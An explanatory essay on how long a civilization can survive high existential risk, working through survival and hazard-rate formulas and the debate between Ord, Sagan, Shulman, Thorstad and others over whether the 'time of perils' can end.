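# How long a civilization can survive high technological risk

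## What high risk means and how survival is calculated

In existential risk research, philosophers, economists and natural scientists study how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its future in some other way. Much of this work concerns technology. For most of their history, humans could not destroy themselves as a species. Nuclear weapons may have changed that, and advanced biotechnology and artificial intelligence may add other ways to do it. This raises the question of how long a civilization can live with the power to end itself, and whether the danger ever passes.

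The best-known form of the question comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994), who in *Pale Blue Dot* imagined a history that many planets might share. Life evolves, intelligence appears, and the intelligent species discovers science, which soon gives it the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations limit what anyone may do with that power and "safely pass through the time of perils". Others perish. Sagan thought of the critical period as a few centuries in the life of a planet 4.5 billion years old, and noted that the technology that lets a species wipe itself out also lets it travel to other worlds. His scenario is not an estimate. Nobody has observed another civilization, and ours is still in the dangerous period, so any answer has to come from reasoning about what the risk is and how it accumulates over time.

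### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took up Sagan's phrase. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. He does not count new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could eventually recover from them. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys this potential, and existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period.

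The philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted in Bostrom (2012), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, showed how much recovery matters by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because only the one that kills everyone ends human history, which might otherwise continue for another billion years. Bostrom adds that people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilization, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they wouldn't.

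This distinction matters most for nuclear war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains that he did not rate its existential risk higher partly because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilization. He also expected the arsenals to grow.

Extinction is easy to recognize, but defining existential catastrophe as extinction has two problems. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will go extinct eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition would have to specify premature extinction. It would also miss outcomes that look about as bad, such as a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the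 Earth can support. A definition that includes these outcomes is harder to apply, because someone living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether it would last. An estimate that counts such cases is therefore partly a judgement about all of later history.

Published figures do not always refer to the same event. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the field's reasoning, cites three estimates for the period to 2100: Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance of a collapse of civilization, and a median estimate of 19% for human extinction from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. Rees's figure includes collapses from which people might recover, so it cannot go into the same formula as Ord's.

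### Constant risk

In the simplest case, a civilization faces the same probability r of existential catastrophe every century. Its probability of surviving one century is 1 − r. To survive two, it must survive the first and then the second, so the probabilities multiply to (1 − r)². For N centuries, the probability is (1 − r)^N.

The expected number of centuries survived is the average over many imagined civilizations that all face the same r. Each one that completes its first century adds one to the tally, each one that completes its second adds another, and so on, so the average is

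E = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying every term by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, so (1 − r)E = E − (1 − r), which gives E = (1 − r)/r.

In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord puts the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about one in six, and dates the dangerous period from the invention of nuclear weapons. He does not expect the risk to stay at that level, but if it did, the expected survival time would be (5/6)/(1/6), or five centuries. The typical civilization would not last that long, because a few very long-lived ones pull up the average. The chance of surviving falls to 50% after about 3.8 centuries, 16% after ten, and about 1% after twenty-five.

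If the risk per century, r, stays constant, how much longer a civilization can expect to survive doesn't depend on how long it has already survived. At a risk of one in six, it can expect five more centuries at the start and still five more after surviving the first five. Lowering r to 1% raises the expectation to 99 centuries, and lowering it to 0.1% raises it to 999. But for any constant r above zero, the chance of survival still approaches zero over time.

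One in six is a degree of belief. Bostrom stresses that probabilities in this field generally express how confident a reasonable observer should be on present evidence. Suppose an observer thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in six in every century or one in a thousand in every century. The chance of lasting 100 centuries is practically nil if the risk is high and about 90% if it is low, so the observer should average the two and put the chance of survival at about 45%. It would be a mistake to average the risks instead, which gives about 8.4% per century and implies a survival chance of roughly 1 in 6,300. So believing that risk is high this century is not enough to make a long future hopeless. One must also be confident that the risk will stay high.

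### Risk that changes over time

Real dangers rise and fall, and for these the useful quantity is the hazard rate, written δ: the chance per unit of time that catastrophe strikes now, given that it has not struck yet. Over a very short interval dt the chance of catastrophe is δ dt and the chance of getting through is 1 − δ dt. Surviving a long period means getting through every one of its short intervals, so all these factors multiply together. Their logarithms add, and the logarithm of 1 − δ dt is very nearly −δ dt. The chance of surviving to time T is therefore

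S(T) = exp(−∫ δ dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

The integral is the cumulative risk, H, and S = e^(−H). H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A cumulative risk of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, and a cumulative risk of 2 leaves 14%. Ord's one in six corresponds to a steady hazard of about 0.18 per century. This is slightly more than one sixth because the later part of the hazard applies only to civilizations that survived the earlier part.

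*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives from this formula a condition that most of the later arguments depend on. A civilization has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if its cumulative risk over all future time is finite. Cumulative risk is the area under the curve of the hazard rate plotted against time, and this area can grow without limit even if the curve slopes downward. The table compares four paths, with t in centuries, starting at t = 1.

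| Hazard per century | Cumulative risk by century 1,000 | Chance of surviving to century 1,000 | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.2 | about 200 | practically nil | 0 |
| 0.2/t | 1.38 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.2/t² | 0.2 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.2 in the first century, then halving each century | 0.4 | 67% | 67% |

On the path 0.2/t, the hazard has fallen to 0.2% per century by century 100, and people alive then would reasonably think their world very safe. But the total hazard keeps rising slowly, and the civilization's chance of having survived halves each time its age grows 32-fold. On the path 0.2/t², later centuries add so little that the total never passes 0.2. On the halving path, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4, which gives a survival chance of e^(−0.4), or about 67%.

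A small change in how fast the hazard falls can determine whether a civilization has any chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the product of a technology level that grows as (1 + t)^k and a danger index that safeguards reduce as (1 + t)^(−2). If k is 1/2, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of long-run survival is 14%. If k is 3/2 and safeguards improve at the same rate, the hazard still falls forever, but the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of long-run survival is zero. Long-run survival is possible only if k is below 1, because at k = 1 the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t) and the cumulative risk is already infinite.

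"For ever" is an idealization. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, notes that if an outside limit such as the death of the last stars arrives in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1%. Over a finite future, the hazard need not keep falling, provided it gets low enough. Existential security, Ord's term for a condition in which risk is low and stays low, has to meet one of these tests.

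### State risk and step risk

Whether waiting is dangerous depends on the source of the risk. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates with the time spent in a condition. One example is the risk of a thermonuclear war that devastates civilization, which grows the longer countries coexist with no authority above them. A step risk comes from making a particular transition and disappears once the transition is complete. Building the first superintelligent machine might be a step risk. Its danger would depend mainly on the preparations, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the final leap took milliseconds or hours.

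In the formula, a state risk with hazard δ that lasts for a time T multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−δT), while a step with probability p of disaster multiplies it once by 1 − p. Suppose a civilization faces a state hazard of 0.05 per century and must at some point take a step that now carries a 10% risk. Waiting a century before the step multiplies its chance of survival by e^(−0.05), reducing it by about 5%. The delay improves its overall chance only if a century of preparation brings the risk of the step below about 5.4%. These numbers are invented, but most disputes over whether to hurry or delay a technology are about what the actual values are.

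Steps can also come in a series. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who call the risk from such steps transition risk, discuss a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones in which each new technology is an experiment with some chance of ending civilization. Running the same experiments sooner changes the date of a disaster but not its probability. Stopping avoids the remaining experiments but doesn't reduce the state risk from technologies that already exist. If that risk stays constant and above zero, the chance of survival still falls toward zero over time.

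### The natural baseline

Humans have always faced some state risk from nature, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to set an upper limit on that risk. If nature had a constant chance μ per year of wiping out humanity, the probability of surviving t years would be e^(−μt), so a high μ would make our long survival very unlikely. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, and one in ten at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000. Applying the one-in-ten standard to the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000 per year.

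This lowest figure is also the least cautious of the three, since it treats the survival record of earlier human species as our own. The fossil record could also mislead us, because only a species that has survived can date its fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how large this bias could be. In their simplest model, where the capacity for science arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias changes the ceiling by no more than a factor of two. The ceiling no longer holds if that capacity always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they consider this implausible.

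A risk of 1 in 870,000 per year is about 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord's estimate of one in six is about 1,450 times as high, although it also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, while the upper limit on natural risk covers only extinction. If his estimate is even roughly right, nearly all of the present risk comes from human activity. Humanity's long survival can't be used to set an upper limit on human-made risk, because earlier humans never faced nuclear or engineered biological weapons.

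### Five views

Sagan and Ord think the danger can be temporary, and that a civilization that survives a few perilous centuries may lower its risk and keep it low. Thorstad, who assumes the high estimates without endorsing them, replies that there is little reason to expect risk to fall so steeply and stay low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technological growth can shorten the danger because it brings protective technologies sooner and makes societies rich enough to spend more on safety. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilization unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Others believe the risk is overstated, since a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it reached virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and left any survivors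 unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. *Extinction of the human species* sets out this requirement but still treats the threat as serious.

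## The view that the danger is temporary

On the time-of-perils view, existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The evidence that risk is high now comes from technologies that exist or that people are developing. That same evidence seems to count against the predicted fall. As Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*, if risk is high because technology has become so destructive, one might expect more advanced technology to raise it further. People who hold the view therefore have to explain what will bring the risk down.

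### When the danger began

Ord dates the dangerous period from 1945, when the first atomic bomb was detonated. In his account, humanity then became powerful enough that it might be able to destroy itself, and human activity became a greater threat than nature. The change was abrupt, as a single bomb did as much damage to Hiroshima as thousands of ordinary bombs, and six years later one thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War.

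The few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have ended civilization, and Ord himself places most of the increase in risk much later. He thinks humanity faced about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse over the whole twentieth century. His estimate for this century is 1 in 6, about 17 times as high, and he thinks biotechnology and artificial intelligence may be much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom, he expects the risk to be even higher next century.

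Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) lists dangerous technologies with the dates when people acquired each one and when they understood what it could do. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered the damage until 1974. The first nuclear weapons were built in 1945, but scientists did not understand the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. In both cases people lived with the danger for about four decades before they understood it. Sagan concluded that other dangers of our own making were probably still undiscovered, and that some of them were perhaps worse.

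Sagan did not think humanity could escape the danger by giving up technology. A simple farming society would need strict controls on new knowledge and an elite powerful enough to enforce them, which would invite abuse and rebellion. Sooner or later, competition and the wish for a better life would bring the technology back. A return to hunting and gathering would be worse, because the Earth could feed at most a few tens of millions of people that way. Neither society could deflect an asteroid. He wanted to keep the technology and change government, industry, ethics, economics and religion within decades or even years. He admitted this might be too difficult, but noted that people have often made lasting social changes that nearly everyone had thought impossible.

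### Parfit's hinge of history

Parfit made a similar claim in moral philosophy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), quoted in the reference entry *Hinge of history*, he wrote that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history". He named the idea in *On What Matters* (2011), writing "We live during the hinge of history". His reasons were that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If we act wisely in the next few centuries, he wrote, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and our descendants could spread through the galaxy. He doesn't say in this passage how likely we are to act wisely.

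People live at a hinge of history if their decisions affect the long-term future more than decisions made at other times, which is slightly different from living in a time of perils. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) quotes Parfit's passage and questions whether people alive now have that much influence. Present decisions have an exceptional effect on survival only if the danger later passes. If risk stayed at one in six per century for ever, the present would be dangerous but hardly a hinge, because later dangers would soon destroy whatever people saved today.

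Both ideas imply that the present is unusual, and some people distrust any argument that implies this. Sagan discusses a calculation by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who assumed that we probably live in the broad middle of our species' lifetime. Gott calculated that humanity will last at least 12 more years and at most 8 million, with 97.5% confidence in each limit. Sagan replied that we know more about our position than this, because no earlier generation could have wiped out the species or settled other worlds. He concluded that our short-term prospects are worse than Gott calculated, and that our long-term prospects are better if we survive the short term.

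### Ord's two tasks

Ord argues that the present level of risk can't continue because humanity will either reduce it or destroy itself. He therefore thinks the period is unlikely to last more than a few centuries. At a risk of one in six per century, the arithmetic supports him, but it doesn't show which outcome is more likely. A perilous period with a lower risk could last much longer.

Ord thinks humanity will probably survive the period of high risk. People cause the greatest risks, so they can also reduce them. The first stage of his strategy is to reach existential security. The reference entry *Existential security* divides this into two tasks: preserving humanity's potential by reducing the most pressing risks, and protecting it by building norms and institutions that keep future risks low. Ord thinks people can work on both at once. Humanity would begin what he calls the long reflection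 only after reaching security, and would use it to work out what kind of future is best.

The second task is demanding because even a low risk is eventually fatal if it stays constant. Ord notes that at 1% per century, humanity could expect to last only another 5% as long as it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks would total only 10% over all future time, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be slightly above 90%.

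The risk could also stop falling once it was low enough for the civilization to last as long as it needs to. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have a 90% chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to reduce the risk to a constant level of about 1 in 95 million per century. That is about 16 million times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

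Ord thinks a continuing decline may be easier to achieve than it looks. Research, institutions and habits of caution from one century can also protect later ones, so constant effort could keep lowering the risk. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, in which case new risks would eventually stop appearing. The first argument assumes that later generations maintain what they inherit, and the second is a conjecture that nobody can yet check.

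### Shulman's reasons for expecting safety within centuries

The researcher Carl Shulman relies more on technology. He set out his case in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay which argues that existential risk will persist. Shulman thinks it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, for seven reasons:

1. Wealth and technology will protect people against every kind of natural disaster.
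2. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization, installed everywhere, will stop biological threats.
3. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will have the technology to survive a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause.
4. Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so they can regrow after a disruption.
5. Settlements in space will survive disasters that strike only one place.
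6. AI systems that share human goals will block threats from systems that don't.
7. Advanced technology will make policies stable. The same AI police could enforce a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and the world will probably keep changing until it settles into some stable arrangement.

Detectors and stockpiles help only against the disasters that people designed them for. AI and stable policies would have to stop any unforeseen danger that could reach every settlement, so much of the case depends on these two reasons. Shulman gives no separate probability or date for any of the seven reasons.

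Overall, he thinks civilization is more than 50% likely to reach such a robust state, and believes Ord would agree. Suppose the chance is exactly 50%, and that the risk per century is 1 in a million in the robust state, a figure from the same discussion, and stays at one in six otherwise. A civilization in the robust state would last 100 million years on average, so its life expectancy before anyone knows the outcome is about 50 million years. *The discount rate is not zero* gives an expectation of 8,200 years. With the same risks, the chance of reaching the robust state would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to produce a figure that low.

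Shulman supports this reasoning with a result by the economist Martin Weitzman. When people are unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods, because the possibilities with high rates soon stop contributing. A commenter objected that another economist, Gollier, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2004 by averaging the future values of investments instead of their present values. That dispute is about how to judge investments. It doesn't affect the overall chance of survival, which is the average of the chances under each possibility.

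A civilization can have a long life expectancy and still be likely to die out soon. If the chance of reaching the robust state were only 1%, life expectancy would be about a million years, yet most such civilizations would die out within a few centuries. Shulman's arithmetic is a good reason to take a long future seriously even if one doubts that the danger will end, but his belief that it probably will end rests on the seven reasons.

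Stability can also preserve a bad outcome. In an inescapable dystopia, existential risk would be zero only because the catastrophe had already happened. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, consider less extreme cases, rejecting the assumption that nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. They think values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people today can influence which ones do. A civilization could therefore leave the time of perils and still lose much of what it might have achieved. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill proposes a broader goal, viatopia, which is a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. He thinks such a society would plausibly have very low existential risk, but would also need to let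 many different moral views flourish.

### Will humanity become wise enough?

Sagan thought the deeper problem was that humanity had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". If wisdom caught up, people could keep their technology and manage its dangers. Bostrom described a modest version of this hope in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over the century as prejudices recede, insights accumulate and people get used to thinking about global risks and abstract probabilities.

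Ord applies the idea to humanity. Mammal species typically last about a million years. If that span were scaled to an eighty-year human life, humanity would be sixteen, old enough to get into serious trouble. He hopes it will mature by acquiring what he calls civilizational virtues, such as prudence, patience, self-discipline and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

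In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that Sagan and Ord say little about what this wisdom consists of or why it should grow quickly, and don't explain how it would reduce risk by the required amount. In his models, risk starts at 20% per century and must fall to something like 0.1% or 0.01% to count as low after the perils, a 200- to 2,000-fold reduction. He considers the trends Bostrom mentions far too modest for this, and notes that Bostrom attributes the hope to an optimist and doesn't claim it would be enough.

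Thorstad then tests two of the virtues. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, not mainly that of one nation's people. But for a large nation with at least 5% of the world's population, unification would multiply the number of people its government answers to, and so the importance it attaches to reducing existential risk, by at most twenty. To act more patiently, governments can appoint commissioners for future generations or set up citizens' assemblies to represent them. Thorstad accepts that such measures help, but he doubts that they could persuade largely impatient people to make great sacrifices for the far future, and he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

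The calculation about unity leaves out distrust between countries. Two governments may both care a great deal about extinction and still keep nuclear arsenals aimed at each other because neither trusts the other to disarm. A united world would have no such rivals, so unity could remove a cause of the risk as well as strengthen the incentive to reduce it. The limit of twenty also applies only to China and India, the only countries with more than 5% of the world's population. The factor is about 25 for the United States, which has about 4%, and more than a thousand for a country of six million people, which matters if small countries can host dangerous laboratories. But a stronger incentive does not guarantee a proportionate fall in risk. Thorstad accepts that some virtue, or several together, might be enough, but says nobody has argued this in detail.

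Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that a civilization can have virtues, because institutions can produce good conduct that doesn't depend on the virtue of each member. Science corrects the biases of individual researchers through shared routines. Environmental protection grew in a similar way, as scientists noticed risks, activists publicized them, and governments responded with laws and treaties. This gives Ord's idea part of the mechanism that Thorstad asks for. One of Sandberg's examples of global coordination is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on CFCs, which countries agreed to thirteen years after the threat to the ozone layer was discovered. But they had been using these gases for decades by then, and the damage was slow enough to leave time for a treaty, whereas an engineered pandemic might spread too quickly for one.

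Recent evidence that civilization is becoming wiser is mixed. In his 2024 update, Ord judged that the risk from climate change was falling, partly because of progress in controlling carbon emissions, but that the risk of nuclear war had risen with the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. The COVID-19 pandemic exposed weaknesses in global institutions, though it also sped up vaccine development.

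Sandberg concedes that humanity does not yet have much control over its collective actions, because no authority stands above states. He also points out that MacAskill and Ord usually place the long reflection after humanity has dealt with the pressing existential risks, but humanity presumably needs virtue before then to deal with them. Sandberg's answer is gradual improvement, in which better institutions help people build still better ones. He does not estimate how long this would take.

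## The view that the danger persists

If humanity needs many centuries to become safe, it may not survive that long. This is the central difficulty in *High risk, low reward*, where Thorstad takes the high published estimates of risk as given, assumes a risk of 20% per century, and works out what follows. Thorstad (2022) made an earlier version of the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

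Thorstad starts from the objection that more powerful technology should keep risk high unless something brings it down. He considers three things that might lower it (growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of other planets) and finds the case for each inconclusive. He sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. He has therefore shown only that these three explanations give little reason to expect the danger to end soon, not that it will last.

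New technology brings new means of protection as well as new dangers, so stronger technology does not necessarily mean higher risk either. The risk depends on which of the two grows faster. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a modest difference between those growth rates determined whether a civilization had any chance of surviving indefinitely.

### Thorstad's model

Thorstad asks how much good it does to reduce existential risk. He gives every century of human existence the same value, v. If v is 1, the value of the future equals the expected number of centuries that humanity survives, so we can read his results as gains in humanity's life expectancy.

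Suppose first that the risk per century stays at r forever, and that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. A civilization that survives can expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one and (1 − r)/r later ones. The expected gain is therefore fr × 1/r, or f centuries. A 10% cut adds a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and a surviving civilization can expect five centuries. At 2%, it raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but a surviving civilization can expect fifty centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century.

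More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If an action cut the risk by 10% in every future century, from 20% to 18%, life expectancy would rise from 4 centuries to about 4.6. A permanent 90% cut would raise it to 49. Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are worth more than ours, for instance because more people live in them. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half of the present century if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 times the present century if value grows with the square of time. The gains are limited because, at 20% risk, humanity is unlikely to reach the centuries that would be worth most.

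The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, with risk r in each, and that risk then drops to r_l and stays there. The chance of surviving the period is (1 − r)^N. A civilization that survives can expect (1 − r_l)/r_l more centuries, and Thorstad calls their value V_safe. If r_l is 0.1%, V_safe is 999 centuries.

As before, the action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving it brings the century itself and some chance of each later perilous century, which together are worth

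v[1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)^(N−1)] = v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r.

It also brings a chance of (1 − r)^(N−1) of getting through the remaining perilous centuries to safety, which is worth (1 − r)^(N−1)·V_safe. Adding the two amounts and multiplying by fr gives the value of the action:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_safe.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous period. It cannot exceed fv, which is a tenth of a century for a 10% cut in risk, so any large gain has to come from the better chance of reaching safety. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, with a risk of 20% per century during it and 0.1% per century afterward, the gain during the period is 0.04 centuries. The gain from the better chance of reaching safety is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries.

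The table applies the formula to a 10% cut in this century's risk when r is 20%. Gains are in centuries.

| Length of the peril | Chance of surviving it | Gain if later risk is 1% | Gain if later risk is 0.1% | Gain if later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
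| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The text of the paper's penultimate draft gives a gain of 160 centuries for a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.1%. This appears to be an error, since the formula and the draft's table both give 16, and 160 is the gain at 0.01%.

### A short peril and very low risk afterwards

The expected gain from reaching safety is large only if the perilous period is short. At 20% risk per century, each extra perilous century multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 0.8, so the expected gain halves about every three centuries. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

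The risk afterwards, r_l, must also be very low, because V_safe is roughly 1/r_l centuries. If risk falls from 20% to 1% after two centuries, the gain is still only 1.6 centuries. A safer future can partly make up for a longer peril, since a post-peril risk ten times lower offsets about ten more centuries of danger.

The same two conditions determine how long humanity can expect to last. If the later risk is 0.1%, life expectancy is about 641 centuries when the peril lasts two centuries, 111 when it lasts ten, and 15 when it lasts twenty. If the peril lasts fifty centuries, life expectancy is barely more than the four centuries expected if the danger never ends. Harris, in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, puts the limits at 50 centuries of peril and 1% risk afterwards. These limits are generous, since nearly all of the gain in life expectancy disappears well before either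 is reached.

In a short peril, higher risk can make efforts to reduce it more rewarding, contrary to what Thorstad's title suggests. If the peril lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 16 centuries when present risk is 20%, but only 2 when it is 2%. The gain from reaching safety is largest when the risk per century is 1/N, where N is the number of perilous centuries. That is 50% for a two-century peril and 5% for a twenty-century one. Above that level, higher risk does lower the gain, because a civilization saved this century will probably perish in a later one.

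### How much a small chance of safety counts

Critics reply that a short peril can matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20%. The 10% cut in risk gains 160 centuries in the first case and 0.1 centuries in the second. The average gain is 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 16.1 centuries, and more than 99% of it comes from the short peril. The constant-risk case would contribute more only if they put the chance of the short peril below about 1 in 1,600.

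Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell's general version of this reply, that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the expected stakes high. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero, and that such certainty is very hard to justify.

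The arithmetic is correct but, as with Shulman's, a high average does not make survival likely. The person who sees a 10% chance that the peril is short should still put the chance of ever reaching safety at only 6.4%, because 36% of civilizations die out even if the peril lasts two centuries.

Thorstad argues that even a 1% chance may be far too high for the time-of-perils view. The versions that yield enormous values claim that risk is now 10–20% per century, that it will fall within a few centuries to perhaps between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of that level, and that it will stay there without exception for a million or a billion years. Countless other detailed stories about the future are possible, and most must be very improbable because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Thorstad therefore thinks a detailed story needs strong evidence before anyone gives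 it even a 1% chance. He gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, which deserves practically no probability.

He adds that people weaken their case each time they make this reply. Suppose a project seems a billion times as valuable as its alternatives. If its value depends on a claim with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the advantage shrinks to a factor of ten thousand. A second assumption that is just as doubtful, perhaps about ethics or decision theory, would eliminate the advantage.

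In a comment on the essay, Yetter-Chappell replied that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that a time of perils is far more credible than endless carols. He added that, as he remembered it, Thorstad had called the case for a time of perils inconclusive in his published paper and had not argued that its probability was negligible. An inconclusive case could easily deserve a credence of 10%, so the disagreement is about how strong the existing arguments are.

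David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, listed 18 premises that one version of the view might need. In this version, AI systems that share human goals end the danger, which makes reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard offers the calculation only as an illustration, and warns that the premises are correlated and that some may not be necessary.

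Many of the 18 premises also concern matters unrelated to survival, such as the value of future lives or whether morality allows us to add up the welfare of different people. Only five deal directly with the fall in risk: that such AI could handle all other existential risks, that it would stop any hostile AI built later, that it would keep its goals, that no malicious group would ever control it, and that no unknown danger remains. If we again make the artificial assumption that the premises are independent, five at 75% each give a 24% chance that all are true, and five at 50% give 3%. These figures are much closer to the critics' 10% than to the tiny probabilities Thorstad has in mind.

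Thorstad's argument about detailed stories also applies to his own comparison case, because a risk that stays at 20% per century for fifty centuries is a very specific path. People who accept the high estimates already believe that risk has risen more than a thousandfold above the natural baseline within a few generations. It could stay near its new level, rise further, fluctuate or fall. A permanent ten-thousandfold fall is the most extreme kind, and much smaller falls still matter for survival. If risk dropped from 20% to 1% per century after two centuries, life expectancy would be about 65 centuries, compared with 4 if it never dropped.

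Uncertainty about a constant risk also favours longer survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, contrasts the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% per year with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. If annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the average life expectancy corresponds to a constant risk of 0.018% per year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

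Survival would also be evidence that the risk is low. Someone who initially considers a constant risk of 20% per century and one of 0.1% equally likely should, after ten centuries of survival, be about 90% confident in the lower figure. Estimates of the risk should therefore tend to fall in civilizations that survive, even if the risk itself never changes.

### Perils of uncertain length, and perils that return

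Thorstad treats the length of the peril as known in his table. If it is unknown, the expected gain from reducing risk is the average of the gains for each possible length, weighted by probability. Suppose the peril is equally likely to last two centuries or twenty, with a risk of 20% per century during it and 0.1% per century afterwards. The average length is eleven centuries, and if the peril lasted exactly that long, a 10% cut in this century's risk would gain about 2.2 centuries. But the average of the gains for two and twenty centuries is 8.2 centuries. A fair chance of a short peril therefore makes the expected gain much larger than the average length suggests.

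In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán built a more flexible model for Rethink Priorities. It works in years instead of centuries and lets the risk change in any way over time, so a perilous period can have any length and can return. One example assumes that the universe lasts 10,000 years and that the risk is 20% over the first hundred years and 0.01% per year after that. Humanity can then expect to survive about 5,117 years, and halving the risk for only the first five years adds 28.6 years.

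Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* summarizes results for 20 scenarios, which combine four paths of risk with five assumptions about how the value of a year changes over time. The four paths are constant risk, one perilous period, two perilous periods, and exponentially declining risk. The perilous periods have fixed lengths. Muñoz Morán left simulating uncertain inputs to later work, so the model does not yet produce a probability-weighted result.

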